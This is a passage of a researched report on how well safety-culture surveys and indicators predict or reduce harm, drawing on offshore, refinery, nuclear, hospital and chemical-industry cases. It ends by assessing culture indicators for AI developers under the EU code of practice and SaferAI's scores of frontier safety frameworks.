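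Survey answers and precursors can also move in opposite directions across a whole industry. Havtil's *RNNP*, a regular review by the Norwegian offshore regulator, found that in 2017 workers' answers about safety culture got worse while indicators of major-accident risk improved. Havtil then sent people to interview workers, more of whom were worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased the risk. In 2021 the overall major-accident indicator for offshore work fell again, and Havtil described its longer-term trend as positive. So the worse answers don't seem to have foreshadowed a lasting rise in risk, though they may have prompted companies to fix something in time to prevent one.

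### Assessments that came before an accident

In a few cases, somebody had assessed a site's culture or performance before something went badly wrong there. These cases show how indicators can fail, but not how often they work, because people rarely write up assessments that came before an uneventful year. Sometimes the assessment misses the problem, and a better measure might help. In other cases it finds the problem but nobody with authority acts in time, so a better survey would have made no difference.

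#### Snorre A

Workers on Snorre A, a North Sea platform, took a safety-culture survey in 2003. On 28 November 2004 the operator, Statoil, was preparing to reuse part of an old well, which is cheaper than drilling a new one, according to Equinor Industriminne, the company's history site. As the crew pulled out a length of pipe, it acted like a piston and sucked gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through a worn section of casing, reached the seabed and rose around the platform, but didn't ignite.

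Statoil's own inquiry blamed poor planning, a poor grasp of the risk and a failure to follow the company's governing documents, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reported. A longer analysis the following year found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes, according to *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) from Equinor, as Statoil is now called. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the 2003 survey with two investigations of the blowout and found that the survey's description of the platform was dramatically different from the investigations'.

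The survey seems to have missed problems in the organisation's safety culture. Its results conflicted with the investigators' findings, which casts doubt on whether the score measured the culture at all. The accident alone would be weaker evidence, because one accident at a well-rated site could be bad luck. However, at least 11 months had passed since the survey, so the climate score may have been out of date.

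#### A helicopter squadron

Age can't explain a similar mismatch in the Dutch air force. In September 2013, researchers surveyed a helicopter squadron, asking respondents to choose the description on a five-level maturity ladder that best fitted their squadron for each of 28 topics. In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey with the accident investigation. Respondents had described a squadron that was open and balanced its missions against safety. The investigators found that the crew had not discussed the decision to taxi straight on, and that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

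The title claims more than the study can support, because one accident can't show any relationship, inverse or otherwise. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered the survey, and they described its usual habits, while the investigation concentrated on one crew in the minutes before a collision. Most squadrons would probably look immature if judged by their worst few minutes. The researchers who ran the survey also decided which level of the ladder each of the investigators' findings belonged to. When the co-pilot was irritated by the irritation of the man directing him on the ground, they rated this "pathological", the lowest level.

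#### Texas City

A culture study at BP's refinery in Texas City found problems that the site's injury rate, which was well below the industry average, did not show. The plant's manager commissioned the study in late 2004 from a consultancy, the Telos Group, which surveyed more than 1,000 people and interviewed over 100. Its January 2005 report described intense pressure to produce and an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents among the workers.

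On 23 March 2005 workers overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people. In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board reported that it had found faulty instruments, exhausted operators and years of underinvestment. It also found that BP had relied on injury rates to judge safety, and that senior executives had asked for a further 25% budget cut for 2005.

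Two months was enough time to postpone the restart or move people out of the temporary offices beside the unit, where those who died were working, though not enough to rebuild the refinery. The site's managers had taken the warning seriously enough to write in their plan for 2005 that someone was likely to be killed at the refinery within the next year or so. But the people who controlled the budget had not provided the money or time to fix the refinery.

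#### Deepwater Horizon

The evidence from the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig is more mixed. Its owner, Transocean, had consultants survey and interview the crew from 12 to 16 March 2010. They judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. On 20 April, executives from BP and Transocean were aboard, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work. That day, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

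The presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed failures of management at BP, Transocean and the cement contractor, Halliburton. Among other errors, people on the rig had misread a pressure test that showed the cement was not sealing the well. The survey had found a problem with speaking up, but a reader who looked only at the overall verdict would have missed it, and managers had barely five weeks to respond. The survey also covered only Transocean's people, so it could not have assessed the culture behind the many important decisions about the well that BP's engineers made on shore.

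#### Davis-Besse

The assessment at Davis-Besse came from the NRC's ordinary oversight rather than a staff survey. The NRC regarded the plant as a good performer in the years before 2002. In March 2002, workers found that acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

The NRC's indicators did not detect the corrosion, but there were other signs of it. Rust had been clogging air filters inside the reactor building for years, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The company later concluded in its own analysis that managers had put production first and done the minimum the rules required. The US Government Accountability Office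 found that the plant's reputation had led the NRC to ask fewer questions, so a good rating probably made things worse.

The warning signs at Davis-Besse were also more specific than any culture survey and took less effort to use, because someone only had to ask why the filters kept clogging and insist on an answer.

#### When the same company is warned twice

Even an accident, which is about the clearest warning an organisation can get, may not be enough to prevent another serious incident. In 2010 Statoil had another serious well incident, on its Gullfaks C platform. According to IRIS (2011), a Norwegian research institute, the regulator ordered follow-up studies, including one on why the measures Statoil took after Snorre A had not had the desired effect. A misleading survey could not explain the failure, because Statoil already knew about its weaknesses from the 2005 analysis.

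### Why culture looks so bad afterwards

Investigators of major accidents very often find a poor safety culture. Morrow and colleagues list five such cases from 2005 to 2011, including Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and the Fukushima nuclear accident. These findings don't establish that culture scores predict disasters, because investigators already know the outcome, and this affects what they look for and how they judge it.

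Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned how a historical episode had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told. They also believed they would have foreseen it. In the same way, a manager's decision to postpone an overdue repair, which looked routine at the time, looks like indifference to safety after an explosion.

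The outcome can even change whether an action is judged good or bad. When gas surrounded Snorre A, about 35 people stayed aboard to regain control of the well. They broke several safety regulations, including by restoring main power, and eventually pumped in enough drilling mud to stop the flow (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008), which probably saved the platform. If a spark had ignited the gas, the same decision would surely have appeared in the report as evidence of a poor safety culture.

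Investigators also rarely study sites that had no accident. Suppose a thorough inquiry would find overdue repairs and ignored procedures at 90% of the sites that have a disaster, and at 80% of those that don't. After a dozen disasters, investigators would have found these problems at nearly every site, and the problems would look like the cause. Yet finding them at a site would raise its estimated risk by only about an eighth.

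*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, argues that people can blame a decision on "poor culture" before finding out why it was made. The label may also have encouraged companies to focus on making workers follow rules. At Snorre A, for instance, it would matter whether people ignored the company's documents because they didn't care or because the documents were unusable.

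The investigators may still have been right about Texas City, where the consultants had reached a similar conclusion before the explosion. Assessments written in advance are much better evidence than those written afterwards, and researchers could use them for a fairer test. They could remove the names and dates from the Telos report, mix it with assessments from 20 refineries that didn't explode, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to rate them all. If the reviewers consistently rated Texas City among the worst, the report contained a warning that a regulator could have used. If they rated half the refineries just as badly, a regulator would have found it much harder to know where to act.

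## Does raising the score, or joining a voluntary scheme, reduce risk?

A culture score can predict accidents even if raising it would prevent none. For example, plants with newer equipment might have both higher scores and fewer accidents. To find out whether improving a culture reduces risk, researchers have to try to improve it at some workplaces but not others, and then compare the harm.

Managers also can't raise a score directly, unless they interfere with the survey. They have to change something else, such as how supervisors talk to their crews, and see whether the score rises. A good experiment then checks whether people behave differently and whether fewer get hurt, but most experiments don't measure injuries.

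### Telling supervisors what their crews hear

Dov Zohar, who designed the 1980 questionnaire, also ran some of the first experiments. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes one in which researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about their dealings with their supervisor. Each supervisor received weekly feedback on how often those dealings concerned safety. Section managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority. Supervisors who got the feedback talked about safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. Their workers wore earplugs more, climate scores rose and the rate of minor injuries fell. This is one of the few studies in which the score and behaviour improved and harm fell, though it provides little evidence about serious injuries.

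Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, tested a similar idea at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. They randomly assigned 26 supervisors to two groups of 13. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor in their latest conversation. Supervisors in the experimental group saw a bar chart of their team's answers twice, six weeks apart, and chose their next target scores each time. The control group's workers were phoned too, but their supervisors got no feedback until the project ended.

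The climate score rose from 3.32 to 3.93 out of 5 in the experimental group and from 3.19 to 3.29 in the control group. Two outside consultants, who didn't know which teams were in which group, also inspected the work areas. Their average rating of protection against hazards rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 in the experimental group and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the control group. The inspections are stronger evidence than the survey because workers couldn't raise the inspection ratings by answering questions more favorably.

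Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries, and they cancelled a follow-up planned for a year later because the company changed owners. One supervisor chosen for feedback refused because he was about to retire, so they moved his team to the control group, which weakens the randomisation slightly. Their results include average teamwork ratings as low as 0.77 on a scale whose lowest option was 1, so either the figures or the description of the scale must be wrong.

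The experiment can't show that the better climate caused the better inspections, because the physical fixes may have come first. A supervisor who learns that his crew thinks he cares only about speed may replace a missing guard rail, and the crew may then think better of him. The order hardly matters to the company, but it matters to a regulator who accepts a higher score as proof of improvement, because a poster campaign might also raise the score without making the site safer.

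*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn) cites only eight earlier experiments of this kind, most aimed at supervisors. The study tested a broader programme on 520 staff at five health-care organisations. Safety climate and behaviour scores ended up higher in the intervention group than in the control group. Within the intervention group, they were highest among staff who had seen their work procedures improve and whose supervisors supported the programme. That fits the guard-rail explanation, although cheerful staff may have rated everything higher.

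### Executives on hospital wards

Many hospitals send executives to the wards to ask staff about hazards. In a trial that Eric Thomas and colleagues published in 2005, an American teaching hospital randomly chose which of 23 units would get these visits. Nurses' safety-climate scores afterwards did not differ significantly between the visited units and the control group. However, 73% of the nurses who had attended a visit viewed safety positively, compared with 53% of nurses in the control group.

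The hospital randomised units, not individual nurses, and the nurses who went to meet an executive may already have had a better opinion of management. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the visits work as long as people attend.

Anita Tucker and Sara Singer (2015) studied a more ambitious programme in 56 work areas at randomly selected hospitals. Over 18 months, senior managers watched frontline work, asked for ideas and were supposed to help solve the problems they heard about. On average, the programme worsened staff's perceptions of performance. Results were better where teams started with easy problems and where a senior manager was responsible for getting them solved. This makes sense, because if staff tell an executive about a broken hoist and nothing is done, they learn that reporting is pointless. Neither trial measured harm to patients.

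### The Michigan intensive-care programme

In the best-known case of serious harm falling, intensive-care units in Michigan ran a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, and the median from 2.7 to zero within three months.

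The programme asked doctors to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Units put the supplies on one cart, and nurses used a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Each unit received regular reports of its infection rate. Staff also took part in a culture programme, in which they learned about safety, identified hazards on their own unit and worked with a hospital executive to fix them. The average share of staff with a positive view of the safety climate rose from about 43% to 52%.

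The score, behaviour and harm all improved, but the original study had no control group. A randomised trial of a similar programme in 45 intensive-care units, which Jill Marsteller and colleagues published in 2012, supports the claim that the programme reduces infections. Infections fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in units that started early and from 2.7 to 2.2 in units still waiting to start. Chance may explain some of the difference, because the early group began with a much higher rate and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

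England's attempt to copy the programme shows why the control group matters. Infection rates in adult units fell by about 60% over two years, but they were also falling in units that had not yet joined, so Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) could not separate the programme's effect from the general trend.

People also disagree about why infections fell in Michigan. Press accounts mostly credited the checklist. In 2009 Charles Bosk, Pronovost and two colleagues objected that a checklist does little unless nurses feel able to enforce it and doctors accept being stopped. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues added in a later analysis that staff felt pressure from other units and came to see infections as a problem they could solve.

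Their explanation is plausible, but they wrote it after the programme had succeeded, and one of them, Pronovost, had led it. Every unit was offered the whole package, so the infection figures can't be used to isolate the effect of the culture work. A trial could do this by giving some units only the cart and checklist, others only the culture programme, and others both. Without such a trial, Michigan is good evidence that the combination reduces infections but weak evidence that culture work does so on its own.

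### What the reviews conclude

A systematic review by Sallie Weaver and colleagues (2013) found 33 studies of attempts to improve safety culture in hospitals. Twenty-nine reported some improvement in culture or patient outcomes. But most compared results before and after the programme, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Hospitals are also less likely to publish a paper about a programme that failed.

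Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, found no single model for improving safety culture and concluded that attempts to change established organisations frequently fail. The NRC had commissioned the review to help it judge nuclear plants' plans for correcting weak cultures. Branch and Olson advised assessors to look for an explanation of why the problem exists and how each proposed action would remove it. For example, if staff have stopped reporting faults because repairs take months, a course on speaking up wouldn't remove the cause.

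### Who joins a voluntary scheme?

A company can also try to show that it takes safety seriously by joining an industry scheme. The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, all members had to adopt its ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes told firms to reduce waste but not by how much, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

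Comparing members with non-members isn't enough to judge the scheme, because firms choose whether to join. The scheme may look better than it is if firms that already intend to clean up join to get credit for it, or worse than it is if dirty firms join to look respectable. King and Lenox use the term "symbolic adoption" for a firm taking on the outward form of a standard without changing what it does.

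One study of a voluntary scheme used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. In 1990, the scheme's members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more relative to their sector. Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

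Because members differed from other firms from the start, King and Lenox also compared each firm while in the scheme with the same firm while outside it. This removes any constant difference between firms. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. The comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study therefore found no sign that Responsible Care helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised large reductions that had nothing to do with the scheme.

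Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this left the question open. Their working paper uses an instrumental variable, as the Bank of England researchers did for bank culture. They needed something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied, so they used facts about the firm's other plants. For instance, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's Louisiana plant would then be in the scheme too, even without local pressure there.

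Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in the scheme did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. The method assumes that what happens at a company's plants in one state does not affect pollution at its plants in another. If Dow's engineers used what they learned in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana, the scheme would look better than it is, so the finding of no benefit would still hold. But if Dow moved its most polluting work to Louisiana, the scheme would look worse than it is. The finding of no benefit is therefore more convincing than the finding of higher pollution.

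The results for accidents are different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years. It found that members had fewer accidents, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). This may be because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and kills its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A scheme that spreads good advice may help firms do what is already in their interest, without making them do anything else. The benefit may not have lasted, because Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010.

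Responsible Care does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the scheme began. Limiting that harm was one of the association's aims, and it could do so without reducing pollution.

### After outside certification

Outsiders had long doubted that members kept their promises. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. From 2005 it required every member to have an independent auditor certify its management system and to renew the certificate every three years.

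Researchers tested the new rule by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005, which removes lasting differences between the two groups. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. The emissions study also used instrumental variables to allow for firms' choice to join. An earlier draft of it apparently found that pollution fell after certification, so the result may be sensitive to the method.

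Certification may still reduce risk, because serious accidents are rare enough that these studies could miss a moderate improvement. But the auditors certified that a firm had a management system, and a firm with excellent procedures for reducing waste can still set itself an easy target. According to a government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. That research may have led to better checks, but the average results for accidents and emissions don't show that the checks reduced harm.

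### When companies keep their promises

Governments sometimes reward firms for policing themselves. Toffel and Short mention an agreement that shielded American livestock feedlots from enforcement if they took part in a study of their air emissions. The risk is that the regulator stops monitoring the firm, which then stops trying to police itself.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial plants that had disclosed violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves. They compared these plants with similar ones that had made no such promise, but this accounts for self-selection only where the researchers could observe the differences between plants. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if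 they had a poor compliance record or had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

The last finding can be reconciled with King and Lenox's argument that schemes need sanctions. A firm that promises reform only because it is about to be punished has a reason to stop reforming once the danger has passed. Frequent inspections give every firm a continuing reason to keep its promise. The finding about poor compliers is a bigger problem for regulators, because those plants most need to improve.

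### When the indicator becomes a target

An indicator becomes less reliable once people have a reason to make it look good, which economists call Goodhart's law. Culture indicators are particularly vulnerable because managers often control the data used to judge them.

Suppose a plant manager tells staff just before a survey that a poor result will bring months of extra inspections. If a fifth of them then answer one point higher than they otherwise would, the plant's average rises by 0.2, which is about as much as a typical American nuclear plant differed from the industry average in 2010. The survey's reliability statistics would probably be as good as before.

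Injury counts can be manipulated too, especially when low counts earn bonuses. Walter Cardin, safety manager for the construction contractor Shaw Group at three Tennessee Valley Authority nuclear sites, falsified injury records between 2004 and 2006. This helped the company collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. Prosecutors presented evidence of over 80 injuries he had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2013, and the company paid about $6.2 million in a civil settlement.

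Even a count of fractures, which are supposed to be hard to hide, can be wrong if the person who keeps the records is dishonest. Hospital or insurance records would be more reliable.

Managers can make the record of corrective actions look better without committing fraud. A manager under pressure to shorten the list can close "repair the gas alarm" as soon as someone has ordered the part. An outsider can catch this by inspecting a random sample of closed actions on site. If 10% of closed actions are unfinished, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

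Having an outside body run the survey and hold the individual answers also helps, although it wouldn't stop a manager from coaching staff to give better answers. To guard against that, an assessor needs several indicators that are hard to manipulate together. For example, a manager can't easily make independent inspectors find fewer faults without fixing some. If survey scores improve and the inspectors' findings don't, the assessor should ask why.

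The simplest remedy is not to tie pay to the score. A firm can use the survey only to find problems, and reward or penalise specific, verified conduct, such as finishing a repair or ignoring a warning. This addresses the objection that managers neglect whatever doesn't affect their bonus, which has some support from Commonwealth Bank, where most staff with mediocre risk ratings kept their bonuses.

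### Where harm fell

Government inspections with penalties have a better record than most culture programmes. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used data on 6,842 American factories from 1979 to 1985 and predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Inspectors tend to visit after a bad year, when injuries would probably fall anyway, and the paper's estimates have to allow for this.

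David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) later avoided this problem by studying workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection. They found that injuries at these workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar ones that the regulator had not inspected. The true reduction would be larger if inspected firms reported their injuries more carefully afterwards, as they might have.

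These inspectors come from outside, can impose penalties and look at the work itself. Responsible Care's auditors also came from outside, but they certified management systems. Certification had no clear average effect, so outside audits of management systems alone are probably not enough. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions, and pointed to INPO, which the NRC backs.

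The Michigan programme doesn't completely fit this pattern, because it relied more on cooperation than on penalties. But nurses could stop a procedure on the spot, and every unit saw its own infection rate. The programme also made visible changes to the work, such as putting the right supplies within reach. Zohar's supervisors made an equally specific change to what they talked about with their crews each day.

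No trial has tested outside checks, sanctions and changes to the work separately, so it isn't clear whether a programme needs all of them. The evidence concerns injuries, infections and pollution. There is no direct evidence that any of these measures, or a higher culture score, reduces the risk of rare disasters.

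## Which culture indicators are applied to AI developers?

Several sets of culture indicators now apply to companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union's code of practice lists seven signs of a healthy risk culture. Researchers score what companies promise in their safety policies, and a panel of experts grades the companies on governance and whistleblowing. Outsiders mostly rely on documents the companies wrote, so these indicators measure what developers promise more than how they work.

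### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for meeting those duties. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't sign it has the same duties, but must show that it meets them in some other way.

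The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or recall it. Its first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers culture, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

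The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of that chapter and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, could examine each company closely if it had enough staff. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

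#### Who answers for the risk

Commitment 8 of the code covers responsibility, resources and culture. Under Measure 8.1, a company divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or an independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with risk management and checks it. This person can't also run research or products.
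- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Separating the risk officer from research and products is probably the most useful of these requirements, because an executive who wants to launch a model on time is badly placed to judge whether it is safe to launch. But Commonwealth Bank had a similar division of roles on paper, and its managers still argued for years about who was responsible for which risk. An assessor would therefore need to trace a real decision, such as the release of a particular model, as at a nuclear plant.

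Measure 8.2 requires the company's leaders to oversee whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety researchers need computing power to test models, and they compete for it with product teams. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. The share of promised computing power that a safety team receives would be a good accountability indicator, since it comes from existing records and is hard to fake unnoticed.

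#### Seven examples of a healthy risk culture

Under Measure 8.3, a company promotes a healthy risk culture and makes sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The table paraphrases the measure's seven example indicators and adds, for each, what evidence an assessor would want, who holds it, and how a company could appear to meet the indicator without changing much.

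| Indicator | Useful evidence | Who holds it | How to meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Cases where leaders delayed or changed a launch for safety reasons | Executives and the board | Email the framework to everyone |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Objections that staff raised, and what happened next | Managers and the people who objected | Invite comments after making the decision |
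| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Pay, promotions and reporting lines of the people who assess risk | Personnel staff and the board | Add a line about safety to the appraisal form |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Results for each team, with response rates | The company or its survey contractor | Ask easy questions and report only the average |
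| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A random sample of reports, followed from first concern to outcome | Whoever runs the channel | Close reports quickly without fixing anything |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | The notice and the policy | The company, its workers and sometimes the public | Send the notice, whether or not anyone trusts the policy |
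| The company doesn't retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | What happened to their careers, compared with similar colleagues | Personnel staff, courts and the people themselves | Prohibit retaliation, then remove critics in a reorganisation |

These are only examples, joined by "and/or", and none has a threshold. By contrast, a company that follows the whole list in Measure 8.1, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to satisfy that measure. Leaving out thresholds for culture is defensible, since Morrow and colleagues found none in the nuclear industry after decades of work. But without them, the AI Office has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a company can emphasise whichever indicators make it look best.

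The staff survey is the only one of the seven that measures safety climate directly. The code doesn't specify who should run it, how many people must reply or how many must feel comfortable. A company-wide average could also hide the answers of the people who matter most. Suppose 40 of a developer's 1,000 staff test models for dangerous abilities. If 90% of the others feel comfortable raising concerns but only 40% of the testers do, the company can accurately report 88%. Measure 8.3 is mainly about people with responsibility for systemic risk, so the company should report their answers separately if the group is large enough to keep them anonymous.

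Use of reporting channels is as ambiguous as a count of near-miss reports. The second half of the indicator, whether the company acts on the reports, is more informative. An assessor could pick 20 closed reports at random and ask the people who made them whether anything changed. For anonymous reports, this would require a channel that lets the company and the reporter exchange messages.

The wording on retaliation protects a person "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities", but it isn't clear whether that includes someone who talks to a journalist. The list of examples mentions legal action but not non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise the company. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such agreements and told them they could lose vested equity if they refused. It then released former employees from the agreements and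 said it had never taken back anyone's equity. An employee who expects to sign such an agreement when leaving may stay quiet even without being threatened.

#### What the AI Office can see

Signatories promise to keep records of their processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the code. They don't have to keep these records in one place. The Office could reasonably ask for survey results or records of challenges to a launch, but the code doesn't list either among the records a company must keep. It also doesn't require companies to publish survey results, so the public may never see them.

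METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has drafted an outline of a safety framework based on the code. One of its headings is "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". An outline like this helps companies remember to cover the topic, but it also makes it easy to write only a paragraph of good intentions.

Whistleblowers give the AI Office a source of information that the company doesn't control. The drafters thought existing legal protection was inadequate and recommended a dedicated channel for reports about AI, with anonymous communication and deadlines for replies. The Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. The number of reports will be hard to interpret by itself, as is the number of concerns that staff in other industries take outside their firms.

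### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy describing how they identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and others joined later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that had been published. They all did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

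Each AI developer's framework was scored on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The possible scores were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, with 0% for no mention and 100% for an exemplary provision. Three criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" covers whether the framework expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. "Risk culture" covers commitments to build a risk culture, or components of one such as training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" covers whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to let staff report non-compliance.

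| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
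| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The study's text also gives eight for speak-up culture, but its table shows seven companies at 10% or less, six of them at zero. The scores for tone are less extreme, probably because a company can earn some credit with a few sentences about its commitment to safety.

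#### What earned the points

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, got the highest score for risk culture. Its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. An outsider with access could check both by asking when the company last held a drill and what it changed afterwards.

The other leading scores for risk culture are based on weaker evidence. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory information security training, which is only one part of a safety culture. xAI got 50% partly because it may survey employees about how they expect AI to develop. Such a survey might help the company anticipate risks, but it wouldn't show whether employees feel able to object to a launch.

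Anthropic's 90% for speaking up is better supported. In its framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that executive. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This goes beyond the EU code's examples.

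G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also got 90%. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote to explain this score, G42 promises clear channels, anonymous reporting and prompt attention, but doesn't mention retaliation. Microsoft's framework offers anonymity and protection from retaliation, and got 75%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The score may still be right, but someone with no connection to G42 should probably have checked it.

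#### How much the scores can show

Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored only the published text. A company may have better practices than it describes, or it may break its promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually contains them. The criteria also test only whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is good.

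The frameworks contain what Schein calls espoused values, which had no relationship with performance in Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales's study of American companies. A company could raise its speak-up score from zero to 90% by adding one well-written paragraph to its framework, even if its staff noticed no difference.

It would have little reason to do so to improve its overall score, though. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, which makes up 25% of the total, so the three culture criteria together account for 2.5%. That paragraph would raise the overall score by only three-quarters of a percentage point. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and they are almost no help in judging which companies have the best culture.

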